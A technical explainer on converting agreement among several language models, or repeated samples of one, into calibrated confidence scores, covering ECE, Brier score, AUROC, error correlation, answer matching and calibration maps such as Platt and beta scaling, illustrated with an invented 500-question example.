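# Turning agreement among AI models into calibrated confidence scores

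## Why the share of agreeing models is not yet a probability

Large language models, which are AI systems that write text, often give different answers to the same question. Even a single model can change its answer between runs, because each run involves some randomness. Many users therefore collect several answers and keep the most common one. They also treat agreement as a sign of reliability, trusting an answer more when all five of five models give it than when only two do. Turning that agreement into a probability, such as a 90% chance that the answer is right, is a problem of calibration, which means making stated probabilities match observed frequencies.

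Confidence scores matter because software increasingly acts on them. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that accept high-confidence answers automatically and pass low-confidence ones to a person. The share of models that agree describes only how the answers are spread, even though it lies between 0 and 1 like a probability. Whether the most common answer is correct also depends on the question and on the kinds of mistakes the models make.

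### Terms and a worked example

A panel is the set of models that answer the same question. It can also be a set of samples from one model, that is, several separate runs on the same question. The plurality answer is the one that more panel members give than any other, and the agreement level, or vote share, is the fraction of the panel that gives it. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, writes this fraction as g:

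g = (panel members who give the plurality answer) / (all panel members)

When all the answers are samples from one model, g is usually called self-consistency. A resolved question has a known correct answer, either from an answer key or because the event in question has happened. We can use resolved questions to compare agreement with the truth.

In an invented example, five models answer 500 resolved questions that each call for a short free-form answer. At least two models agree on every question, and no two answers tie for the most models.

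| Models that agree | Agreement level g | Questions | Plurality answer correct | Observed accuracy | Accuracy minus g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 1.0 | 260 | 234 | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.8 | 110 | 94 | 0.855 | +0.055 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.6 | 80 | 60 | 0.75 | +0.15 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.4 | 50 | 30 | 0.60 | +0.20 |

Agreement is informative here, since accuracy rises at every step from two votes to five. But g does not match the actual accuracy at any level. Of the 260 unanimous answers, 26 are wrong, although reading g as a probability would make them all certain. Answers with two votes out of five are right 60% of the time, not 40%.

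The two errors have different causes. At the top, the vote share g equals 1 whenever the panel is unanimous, however hard the question, so even one unanimous mistake makes it too high. Lower down, g doesn't reflect how the dissenting votes are split. If two of five models agree and the other three each give a different answer, no rival answer has more than one vote. Two models are unlikely to reach the same wrong answer by accident when many wrong answers are possible. Because wrong answers scatter, the vote share understates how reliable the leading answer is, an effect Huang and colleagues call diversity-induced underconfidence.

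The answer format also changes the meaning of g. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, points out that on four-option questions agreement cannot fall much below 1/4 even if a model picks at random. For a panel of five, the minimum g is higher, at 0.4, because five votes over four options must put at least two on the same option. Two matching votes are therefore the least agreement possible on such a question, but they would rarely occur by chance on a question whose answer is any whole number from 0 to 999.

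### Reliability diagrams, calibration error and the Brier score

A set of confidence scores is calibrated if, among the answers with confidence p, a fraction p are correct. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, apply this definition to vote share, so among questions with 70% agreement, the plurality answer should be right 70% of the time. Calibration is always relative to a set of questions, and scores that are calibrated on school arithmetic may be badly off on chemistry.

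A reliability diagram shows this by plotting observed accuracy against confidence. Perfectly calibrated scores lie on the diagonal, points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. For the invented panel, the unanimous answers fall below the diagonal, at (1.0, 0.90), and the other three groups fall above it.

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps with a weight for the number of answers in the bin:

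ECE = Σ (questions in bin / all questions) × |accuracy − confidence|

With a panel of five, each agreement level is a bin. In the example, the weighted gaps are 260 × 0.10 = 26, 110 × 0.0545 = 6, 80 × 0.15 = 12 and 50 × 0.20 = 10. They add up to 54, which gives an ECE of 54/500 = 0.108. The absolute value in the formula is essential because agreement exceeds accuracy at the top level and falls below it at the others, so the gaps would otherwise almost cancel. Average agreement over the 500 questions is 0.832 and overall accuracy is 0.836, so comparing only these averages would suggest almost perfect calibration.

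Confidence scores can be calibrated, with an ECE of zero, and still be useless for telling a good answer from a bad one. Suppose someone ignores the votes and assigns a confidence of 0.836 to all 500 answers. All the answers fall into one bin, and the accuracy in that bin is also 0.836, so the ECE is zero.

The Brier score is harder to satisfy in this way. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) credits it to a 1950 paper by Brier, and credits the reliability diagram to DeGroot and Fienberg in 1983. On the invented data, three ways of assigning confidence give these results:

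| Confidence attached to each answer | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement level (1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4) | 0.108 | 0.142 |
| The same figure, 0.836, for every answer | 0 | 0.137 |
| Observed accuracy at each level (0.90, 0.855, 0.75, 0.60) | 0 | 0.128 |

Raw agreement scores worse than ignoring the panel. Each of the 26 unanimous errors gets the maximum penalty of 1, and together they account for over a third of raw agreement's Brier score. The last row uses the same votes as the first and scores best, so the votes were informative and only the scale was wrong.

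A low ECE can also mislead with real models. In *Self-Consistency Boosts Calibration for Math Reasoning*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) took 16 samples per question from several open models, including Mixtral-8×7B, on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics problems. They compared vote share with a method that asks the model whether its own answer is true and uses the probability it assigns to "True". For Mixtral, that method had a much lower ECE than vote share (0.070 against 0.173) but a worse Brier score (0.201 against 0.156). The researchers found that its ECE was low because most answers fell into a few bins, so they made the Brier score their main measure.

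### Ranking is a separate property

Some uses of confidence scores need only a ranking. For example, a reviewer with time to check 50 answers wants the 50 most doubtful ones. The standard measure of ranking is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one. The invented panel has 418 correct answers and 82 wrong ones, which make 34,276 pairs. The correct answer has the higher agreement level in 18,064 of these pairs and the two tie in 9,388, so the AUROC is about 0.66.

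AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not their scale. Replacing 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 with 0.90, 0.855, 0.75 and 0.60 keeps the order, so the AUROC stays at 0.66, but the ECE on these questions drops from 0.108 to zero. Scores of 0.02 for every correct answer and 0.01 for every wrong one would give a perfect AUROC but make no sense as probabilities.

Huang and colleagues found that better ranking did not always come with better calibration on real panels. They built the panels from four small open models (Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Phi-4) with five prompting styles. They averaged the results over several arrangements, including some in which the models saw one another's answers. On GSM8K, vote share ranked answers well, with an AUROC of 0.83, but its ECE was 0.180. On MMLU-Pro, a test of expert knowledge with up to ten options per question, the ECE was lower, at 0.117,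 but the AUROC was only 0.62. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to questions with known answers, then cut the ECE to 0.029 on GSM8K but only to 0.100 on MMLU-Pro. It did not change the AUROC on either test. A poor scale is therefore much easier to repair than weak ranking, which means that the votes hold too little information, and relabelling them cannot add more.

A panel's accuracy is separate from its calibration. Liu found that repeated samples from one model can be better calibrated than a panel of different models, yet less often right. Earlier, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that newer neural networks were less well calibrated than older ones, even though they made fewer classification errors.

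### How raw vote share behaves in practice

The raw share does come close to a probability for base models, which have learned only to predict text. Nakkiran and colleagues drew 50 answers per question from models of the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families, among others, on four sets of mathematics and trivia questions. Base models were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with under a billion parameters. The proposed explanation is that training tends to correct miscalibration because doing so is an easy way to improve a base model's predictions. If the model's most common answer has a 70% share on certain questions but is right on only 60% of them, the model could predict its training text better by giving that answer a lower probability.

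This reasoning fails under the conditions in which most people use these models. Further training that rewards preferred or correct responses does not create that pressure, and the models trained this way were typically overconfident. Step-by-step reasoning also disrupts calibration, because the model cannot predict its answer before working through the problem. Base models that reasoned in steps were underconfident on mathematics. On GSM8K, their most common answer was almost always right but often had only a weak plurality, much like the lower rows of the invented table.

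Ding's audit found a much larger gap between agreement and accuracy at high agreement levels. It sampled GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, 50 times per question on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Average agreement was 0.89, but the plurality answer was right only 48% of the time. Among answers with at least 80% agreement, 48% were wrong. A smaller check on Claude Opus 4.7, a later Anthropic model, used 48 of the questions with ten samples each. Average agreement was 0.94, and 36% of the answers with at least 80% agreement were wrong. Ding notes that a minority of the questions look ambiguous or have a doubtful answer key, so some answers marked wrong may be right. That seems unlikely to account for a gap this large.

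How often a unanimous answer is right depends as much on the subject as on the model. In Liu's experiments, a unanimous panel of four models from different developers was right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, and 76.9% of the time on GPQA. Agreement was 1.0 in both cases, so no single conversion from votes to probability could have been correct for both.

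### From voting to confidence

The practice of treating vote shares as confidence grew out of majority voting over samples, which Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* to raise accuracy. With 40 samples per question, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. They also noticed that the share of agreeing samples correlated with accuracy and suggested using it as an "uncertainty estimate", but did not develop the idea.

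In *Strength in Numbers*, Portillo Wightman, Delucia and Dredze (2023) asked a model each question in many different wordings and used the agreement among the replies as a confidence score. On ten multiple-choice datasets, with the models T0, FLAN-T5 and GPT-3, these scores were better calibrated than the probability the model gave its answer under a single wording. The mathematics study by Wang, Song and colleagues followed in 2024. More recent work treats the vote share as an input to calibration. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) states that self-consistency "is not a correctness probability", but found that it tracked accuracy across 36 combinations of model and dataset.

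Getting from the raw material to a probability takes six steps, in this order:

1. Collect answers from the panel on a set of resolved questions, under the same conditions in which the panel will later work.
2. Measure agreement. This requires a rule for when two answers count as the same, after which the plurality answer and g follow by counting.
3. Fit a calibration map, a function that turns an agreement level into a probability of correctness. The simplest map for the invented panel is the accuracy column of its table, which turns 1.0 into 0.90 and 0.4 into 0.60.
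4. Test the map on resolved questions that played no part in the fitting. Its ECE on the original 500 is zero by construction, which proves nothing. The figure for two votes rests on only 50 questions and has a standard error of about 0.07.
5. Apply the map to questions with unknown answers. When four of the five models agree, the reported confidence is 0.855. A user who withholds every answer below 0.8 would, on the invented data, keep 370 of the 500 questions, a coverage of 74%, and 89% of the answers kept would be right.
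6. Recheck the map on fresh resolved questions whenever the subject, the models or the way they interact changes. Any of these can cause calibration drift, in which a map that was once accurate goes on producing probabilities that no longer match the results.

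## Collecting answers and measuring agreement

The agreement level g depends on which models answer, which answers count as the same, and how many answers there are. Changing any of these can change g, so they must stay the same when a calibration map fitted on resolved questions is applied to new ones. In the panels below, the members answer without seeing one another's answers.

### Different models or repeated samples

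Sampling one model many times is the simplest option, since it needs access to only one system. A setting called temperature controls how much the samples vary. Lowering it makes them more alike, which raises g without improving the answers. Different models also vary in their training data and methods, so one model may never make a mistake that another makes every time.

Error correlation, written ρ, measures how much panel members tend to fail on the same questions. Each answer is marked 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and ρ is the correlation between two members' marks across all questions. A ρ of 0 means that the two fail together only as often as they would by chance, given their error rates, and a ρ of 1 means that they always fail together. Liu measured the average ρ between pairs of members for three kinds of panel. AIME, which appears in the last columns, is an American mathematics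 contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

| Panel | GSM8K | MATH-500 | GPQA | AIME-2024 | AIME-2025 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated samples of one model | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Three Qwen models of different sizes | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Models from different developers | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.47 |

The drop from one model to several is large on almost every test, but the advantage of mixing developers is much less certain. The mixed panel had the higher correlation on three of the five tests, and without AIME-2024, which has only 30 questions, both averages would be 0.49.

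Larger samples of models do show an effect of shared origin. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 349 models with results on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, this rate was about 7 percentage points higher for pairs from the same company and 8 points higher for pairs with the same architecture. In a second set of 71 models, the same-company difference was only 2 points. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, so a panel of the most accurate models tends to offer less variety.

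Company names are a rough guide to how different two models are. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models, including GPT-5.6, by how well a program could compress their texts together, which depends on the patterns the texts share. After correction for chance, pairs with the least similar texts agreed on wrong answers about half as much as pairs with the most similar texts (0.086 against 0.167). The texts came from open-ended prompts and the errors from separate tests, so someone building a panel could use the method before having any resolved questions.

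### More correct answers, but not always better ranking

Lower error correlation helps a plurality vote because scattered wrong answers cannot easily outvote the right one. Liu tested this with two kinds of panel, matched for the average accuracy of their members. Single-model panels sampled one model two, three or four times, with results averaged over four models. Cross-model panels took one answer each from two, three or four of those models. On AIME-2024, the cross-model panels were right more often, by 13.3 points with two members, 16.7 with three and 12.5 with four, but their agreement separated right answers from wrong ones less well, with an AUROC 0.10 to 0.13 lower. On AIME-2025 and GPQA, the accuracy advantage almost vanished, ranging from −0.8 to +3.6 points.

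With 30 questions, each question accounts for 3.3 percentage points of accuracy, and an AUROC has a standard error of nearly 0.1, so the lower AUROC could be due to chance. It could also be real. A mixed panel may find the right answer with only two of four votes while the other two members make unrelated mistakes, and in that case low agreement does not indicate an error.

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, found that other models improve the ranking. Their method scores the answers of one target model. It needs a similarity s between any two answers, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, and combines two kinds of disagreement:

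AU = 1 − (average s between the target model's own samples)

TU = 1 − (average s between the target's samples and the comparison models' samples)

EU = TU − AU

Aleatoric uncertainty (AU) here means the target model's disagreement with itself. Epistemic uncertainty (EU) is the extra disagreement that appears when other models answer, and total uncertainty (TU) is the sum of the two. Suppose the target always gives the same answer, one of four comparison models always gives that answer too, and the other three always give a different one. AU is 0, so self-consistency alone would suggest complete confidence. But the target's average similarity to the comparison models is only 1/4, so TU is 0.75, and EU is also 0.75 because AU is 0.

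The researchers tested this with five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks, including trivia, translation and summarisation. They kept the number of answers equal, with ten samples from the target for AU and two from each of the five models for TU. Across all models and tasks, the AUROC rose from 0.707 with AU to 0.746 with TU. The largest average gain, 0.15, came on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Taking more samples from the target did not match the results from using several models. On TriviaQA, 20 samples from Gemma-2-9B gave an AUROC of 0.71, while one answer from each of the five models gave 0.84.

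The method works poorly when a question has many good answers, as in summarisation, because models can disagree without any of them being wrong. Weak comparison models can also make the confidence scores worse. Llama-3.1-8B was the most accurate of the five on GSM8K, and comparing it with the others lowered its AUROC there from 0.727 to 0.626. MIT News' *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* reports that the team tried more complex ways to build the comparison set, but that taking models from different companies worked best.

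The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to because they concern different answers. Hamidieh and colleagues predicted whether one model's answer was right, and that answer stayed the same whichever models they compared it with. In Liu's experiment, changing the panel also changed the plurality answer. A mixed panel corrects some of a single model's mistakes, but the errors that remain may be harder to detect.

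Experiments with computer code also favour mixed panels. In *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected six programs per problem on the easy part of LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Among problems where at least three of the six programs were wrong, five or more programs made the same mistake on 31% when all six came from GLM4-9B, 49% when all came from Qwen3-8B, and 6% when three came from each model. Part of that drop is automatic, since a group of five in the mixed panel requires both models to make the same mistake, but this is also why such a group is better evidence. The mixed panel's disagreement also tracked correctness more closely than either model's disagreement with itself.

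For most purposes, a reasonable default is three to five models of similar strength from different developers, each giving one or two answers. Sampling one model repeatedly makes more sense when it is the only one available or is much better than the rest. Liu notes that voting does not beat the best member of a very unequal panel.

### When two answers count as the same

The rule for matching answers can change both the chosen answer and the confidence in it. Suppose five models answer a question with 0.5, 1/2, 2/4, 0.25 and 0.25. A program that compares the text character by character finds four different answers and picks 0.25, with g = 0.4. A program that compares values picks one half, with g = 0.6.

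Exact matching is enough for option letters and for whole numbers in a fixed format. Other mathematical answers need a symbolic equality check, where software tests whether two expressions have the same value. A matching rule that is too strict can also mark correct answers wrong when comparing them with the answer key. In Liu's GPQA experiment, the four models were unanimous on 26 of 198 questions, and the grader marked 20 of those answers right. Liu read the other six and found that two were correct but formatted differently, such as "1, 2, and 4" where the key had "1, 2, 4". Correcting those two grades raises the accuracy of unanimous answers from 77% to 85%, which is a large change for a calibration map.

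Longer answers must be compared by meaning. One approach converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Another uses a language model to test whether one answer implies the other. Hamidieh and colleagues tried both on TriviaQA, and the implication test gave TU a higher AUROC for all five models. The difference ranged from 0.005 for Qwen2.5-7B to 0.07 for Mistral-7B.

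Both methods produce degrees of similarity, but counting votes requires separate groups. A similarity threshold does not fully solve this, because answer A can be close enough to B, and B to C, without A being close enough to C, so grouping also requires a rule for such cases. Embeddings can also miss small differences that matter. *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (2025) gives the example of changing < to ≤ in a program, which can make correct code wrong while barely changing its embedding.

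Agreement among programs can be tested more directly by running them. Functional clustering has a model write a varied set of inputs, runs every candidate program on them, and groups the programs that give identical outputs on every input. The agreement level is the share of programs in the largest group, so it can be measured without knowing the correct outputs. Liu applied the same idea to HumanEval+, a set of 164 programming problems, using an average of 24.5 inputs per problem. All four models' programs behaved identically on 147 problems, and the chosen program passed separate tests on 95.2% of those, compared with 52.9% of the other 17.

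Wei and colleagues explain that no general procedure can decide whether two programs always behave the same, so their outputs have to be compared on a finite set of inputs. Programs that differ only on untested inputs will count as agreeing. The approach also assumes that each problem has one correct behaviour.

### Ties and unreadable answers

A panel of four can split 2–2, and a panel of five can split 2–2–1. A rule then has to break the tie without using the answer key. Liu used panels to choose among solutions already written by another model, and broke ties by taking the answer that was more common among those solutions and, if that was also tied, the earliest. His formula for predicting panel accuracy instead counts a tie as correct whenever the right answer is among the leaders, which makes the predicted accuracy too high. A calibration map fitted in the same way would produce confidence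 scores that are too high.

Some replies contain no answer that the software can extract, perhaps because the model ran out of space or ignored the required format. If three of five members agree, one disagrees and one reply is unreadable, g is 3/5 if the unreadable reply is counted and 3/4 if it is not. Ding counts such replies as wrong, while Tieman and Markou record them separately and exclude them from their agreement measure. Keeping them in the denominator is more cautious, since a failure to answer often indicates a difficult question. Unreadable replies must not be grouped as if they were the same answer, because that group could win the vote.

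### Agreement by chance

Members agree by luck more often when there are fewer possible answers. If five members guess at random among four options, at least three will give the same answer 41% of the time. With ten options, this happens 8.6% of the time. If the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, it happens about once in 100,000 questions.

The usual correction subtracts the agreement expected by chance and rescales the rest, so that 0 means no more than chance and 1 means complete agreement:

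corrected agreement = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

The expected value is hard to estimate because models' wrong answers are rarely spread evenly across the wrong options, some of which look more plausible than others. Tieman and Markou therefore estimate it separately for each question. For any pair of models, they measure how often two wrong answers to that question coincide among the other 36 models, and combine this with the pair's own error rates. Pairs still agreed on wrong answers more often than this baseline predicted.

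A calibration map for a single format needs no such correction. If agreement among three out of five votes is weak evidence on four-option questions, accuracy at that level will be low on the resolved questions, and the map will assign it low confidence. Problems arise when one map covers several formats.

### Agreement that comes from option position

Models may also be biased toward certain positions in a list of options. When every panel member sees the options in the same order, a shared bias adds to their agreement. Ding tested for this bias on 48 GPQA questions, with the correct answer at each letter from A to D for 12 questions. GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 each answered every question 50 times with the options in the original order and 50 times in each of two random orders.

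If the models chose purely by content, their most common answer would stay the same wherever it appeared in the list. It stayed the same across the orders on only 35% of the questions for GPT-4.1 mini and 56% for GPT-4.1. Both models also chose the last position, D, only about 15% or 16% of the time, whatever answer was there, while an even spread would give 25%.

Accuracy also fell, from 0.50 to 0.29 for GPT-4.1 mini and from 0.46 to 0.39 for GPT-4.1. The models may have been familiar with the published order, or the drop may be partly chance, since the uncertainty ranges overlap with so few questions. Avoiding D does not explain the drop, because correct answers were evenly spread over the letters before the shuffle, so the preference should have lowered accuracy about as much before it as after. The evidence that the answers are unstable is stronger. Fifty samples in one fixed order can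 agree almost perfectly on an answer that changes when the options are reordered.

This is easy to fix by showing each panel member or sample the options in a different random order and counting votes by the content of the answer instead of its letter. A preference for a position then spreads the votes across different answers and lowers g.

### Three measures of agreement

The agreement level uses only the number of votes for the leading answer. Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, compared it with two measures that also use the other votes. Let p₁ be the share of votes for the most common answer, p₂ the share for the next most common, and so on, with m different answers in all:

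Agreement = p₁

Entropy score = 1 − H / log m, where H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

First–second gap = p₁ − p₂

H is the entropy of the votes. It is 0 when all the votes are the same and reaches its maximum, log m, when they are spread evenly over the m answers. Dividing H by log m puts it on a scale from 0 to 1, and subtracting the result from 1 makes higher scores mean more consistency. If the panel is unanimous, log m is 0 and the formula is undefined, so the score is set to 1.

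Their example has ten possible answers and two ways for the votes to fall. In both cases the leading answer has 50% of the votes. In the first, a rival has 49%, and the other eight answers share the last 1%. In the second, the remaining 50% is spread evenly over nine answers, at about 5.6% each. The formulas give:

| Votes | Agreement | Entropy score | First–second gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 49%, and 1% over eight answers | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
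| 50%, and 50% over nine answers | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.44 |

Agreement is the same in both cases. The entropy score is higher in the first because almost all the votes fall on two answers, and the gap is higher in the second because no other answer comes close to the leading one. The gap seems a more sensible guide here to whether the leading answer is right, since a close second is a specific reason for doubt, while scattered votes look more like unrelated mistakes.

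With a panel of five, the entropy score can behave oddly:

| Split of five votes | Agreement | Entropy score | First–second gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–1 | 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.6 |
| 3–1–1 | 0.6 | 0.14 | 0.4 |
| 3–2 | 0.6 | 0.03 | 0.2 |
| 2–1–1–1 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| 2–2–1 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0 |

Dividing by log m lowers the score when votes are spread almost evenly over few answers, so a 3–2 split scores slightly lower than a 2–1–1–1 split. The gap between the top two answers separates 3–1–1 from 3–2 and gives ties a score of 0. For small panels, the gap is the more useful of the two measures to add to g.

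Lyu and colleagues tested the measures on eleven models and nine reasoning datasets, with 40 samples per question. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so their Brier scores are now mainly of historical interest. The table shows six of the models. Its last column gives each model's best result from the alternative methods, such as asking the model for its confidence or using the probability it assigned to its own text.

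| Model | Agreement | Entropy score | First–second gap | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 0.151 | 0.175 | 0.159 | 0.179 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.221 | 0.205 | 0.207 | 0.271 |
| GPT-4 | 0.119 | 0.116 | 0.114 | 0.154 |
| LLaMA-70B | 0.154 | 0.182 | 0.165 | 0.252 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.183 | 0.205 | 0.191 | 0.324 |
| OLMo-7B, tuned on human preferences | 0.268 | 0.253 | 0.259 | 0.523 |

All three measures beat the alternatives on these models, usually by more than they differed from one another. Agreement did best for models not trained on human preferences, and the other two did best for models that were. The researchers recommend choosing a measure on that basis but note that only one pair of models isolates the effect of this training.

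Part of the pattern may have a simpler explanation. The gap can never exceed the agreement level, so using it lowers confidence, which helps when raw agreement is overconfident and hurts when it is not. Results in *Mirror-Consistency* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) fit this explanation. On GSM8K, replacing agreement with the gap improved the ECE of the overconfident model Qwen-turbo from 0.154 to 0.127, but worsened that of GPT-3.5-turbo from 0.081 to 0.170. A fitted calibration map corrects the scale either way, but the gap is worth recording because it may contain information about correctness that g lacks. Saving the full vote counts keeps all three measures available.

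### How many answers to collect

More samples from one model give a more precise estimate of how often it produces its most common answer. If that share is really 70%, the measured share has a standard error of about 0.20 with 5 samples, 0.10 with 20 and 0.065 with 50. With GPT-3.5-turbo, Lyu and colleagues found that 3 to 5 samples gave much better confidence scores than a single one, and that Brier scores usually stopped improving after 15 to 20. Accuracy levels off sooner, at about 8 samples in Liu's experiments. Beyond that point, extra samples mostly give a more precise estimate of the model's existing tendencies, including its consistent errors.

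Adding models can keep helping for longer. When Liu increased the panel from two models to six, accuracy rose from 41% to 73% on AIME-2024 and from 96% to 99% on GSM8K, where there was little left to gain. Hamidieh and colleagues typically saw the largest improvement in AUROC from adding a third model.

The number of answers can also vary by question. Ding simulated a rule that stops sampling once a consensus appears. It used an average of 19.8 samples instead of 50, with no increase in the error rate of the plurality answer. But early stopping changes what g means, because five matching answers and 50 matching answers both give g = 1, although five are much weaker evidence of a stable answer. A calibration map for such a system must be built from resolved questions that went through the same stopping rule, preferably with the number of samples recorded alongside g.

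## Fitting a map from agreement to probability on questions with known answers

After a panel answers a set of resolved questions, each question has an agreement level g and an outcome y, which is 1 if the plurality answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Fitting a calibration map means finding a function of g that predicts y well on these questions and is simple enough to predict well on new ones. The usual fitting methods come from work on classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories. They also work on vote shares, though some handle unanimous answers poorly.

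### A table of observed accuracy

The most direct map sorts the resolved questions by agreement level and uses the accuracy at each level as the confidence. Its weak point is small groups. If the panel was unanimous on only three questions and got all three right, the table would give every later unanimous answer a probability of 1. Smoothing prevents this by adding one imaginary correct answer and one imaginary wrong answer to each level:

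p = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

Here n is the number of questions at the level and k is the number the panel got right, so three out of three becomes 4/5, or 0.8. The formula treats every accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally likely in advance. Given these results, the true accuracy has a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1. Its mean is p, and its middle 95% gives an interval around p.

In the invented 500-question example, the smoothed value for unanimous answers is 235/262, or about 0.897, with a 95% interval from about 0.86 to 0.93. The last column of the table shows Platt scaling, a second map, for comparison.

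| Models that agree | Correct / questions | Observed accuracy | Smoothed accuracy | 95% interval | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 234/260 | 0.900 | 0.897 | 0.86–0.93 | 0.905 |
| 4 of 5 | 94/110 | 0.855 | 0.848 | 0.78–0.91 | 0.840 |
| 3 of 5 | 60/80 | 0.750 | 0.744 | 0.64–0.83 | 0.744 |
| 2 of 5 | 30/50 | 0.600 | 0.596 | 0.46–0.72 | 0.617 |

Smoothing makes little difference in rows with this many questions. The intervals matter more, because they show that with 50 questions, the accuracy of two-vote answers is uncertain by more than ten points in either direction.

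The table assumes only that new questions at each level of agreement resemble the resolved ones, not that accuracy changes with agreement in any particular way. It typically fails when a level has too few questions, since chance can then make four votes look less reliable than three. For a level with no questions, the formula gives 1/2, which reflects only the starting assumption. The table also gives every answer at a level the same confidence, whether the question is easy arithmetic or hard chemistry. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey of these methods, calls the resulting loss of detail "grouping loss".

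### Platt scaling

Platt scaling replaces the separate rows with an S-shaped curve that has two adjustable numbers, A and B:

p = σ(A·g + B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. To fit the curve, software searches for the A and B that minimise the log loss on the resolved questions:

log loss = −Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

The log loss heavily penalises a confident prediction that turns out wrong. On the invented data, the loss is lowest at A = 2.96 and B = −0.71. For a unanimous panel, A·g + B is 2.25, so the estimated probability of a correct answer is σ(2.25) = 0.905. Each extra vote raises g by 0.2, which adds 0.59 to A·g + B and multiplies the estimated odds of a correct answer by about 1.8.

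The curve and the smoothed table differ by at most 0.021. The curve is somewhat more precise where data are scarce, because all 500 questions help determine its two numbers. At two votes, its standard error is about 0.054, compared with 0.069 for the observed accuracy of that row alone. This gain depends on the curve having the right shape.

Platt scaling assumes that the log odds of a correct answer increase linearly with g. This would follow if the scores of correct and wrong answers were each normally distributed with the same variance. Vote shares from a small panel cannot be normally distributed, since they take few values and often pile up at 1, but a straight line can still fit the log odds well, as it does here.

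Platt scaling typically fails when its S-curve cannot match the relationship between agreement and probability. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) points out that Platt scaling cannot reproduce the identity map, p = g, so it distorts scores that were already calibrated. For example, the S-curve that matches p = g in height and slope at 0.5 gives only 0.88 at g = 1. This could matter for base models that answer directly, because Nakkiran and colleagues found that these models' raw vote shares are nearly calibrated.

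Both A and B need fitting. Temperature scaling, a popular simpler method, divides the log-odds of the original score, ln(g / (1 − g)), by a single fitted number T. It has no counterpart to B, so a score above 1/2 stays above 1/2. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, proved that this makes calibration impossible when every confidence is above 1/2 and accuracy is below it. Shen tested the methods on confidence that models stated in words, not on agreement. For Gemma-3-1B on grade-school science questions, temperature scaling lowered the ECE from 0.687 to 0.262, while Platt scaling lowered it to 0.030. The same limit can apply to agreement, as it would for GPT-4.1 in Ding's audit, where agreement was high but accuracy was below 1/2.

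Using a slope from earlier work is also risky. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) applied a fixed multiplier of √3 to the log-odds of averaged forecasts, and their Brier score worsened slightly, from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

### Beta calibration

Beta calibration adds a third adjustable number, which lets the curve bend differently at its two ends:

p = σ(a·ln g − b·ln(1 − g) + c), with a and b not negative

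Beta calibration assumes that the scores of correct answers follow one Beta distribution and the scores of wrong answers follow another. Despite its name, it is a different method from the smoothing above. Software fits a, b and c by minimising the same log loss. With a = b = 1 and c = 0, the formula reduces to p = g, so the method can leave well-calibrated scores unchanged. *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) notes that temperature scaling is the special case where a = b and c = 0.

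Vote shares can equal exactly 1, which is rare for ordinary classifier scores. At g = 1, the term ln(1 − g) is minus infinity, so for any positive b the map gives every unanimous answer a probability p of 1, which is the overconfidence it is meant to correct. Temperature scaling has the same problem. One remedy is to move the shares away from 0 and 1 before fitting, for example by using (votes + 0.5) / (members + 1), which turns five votes out of five into 0.917. Platt scaling applied directly to g doesn't need this adjustment.

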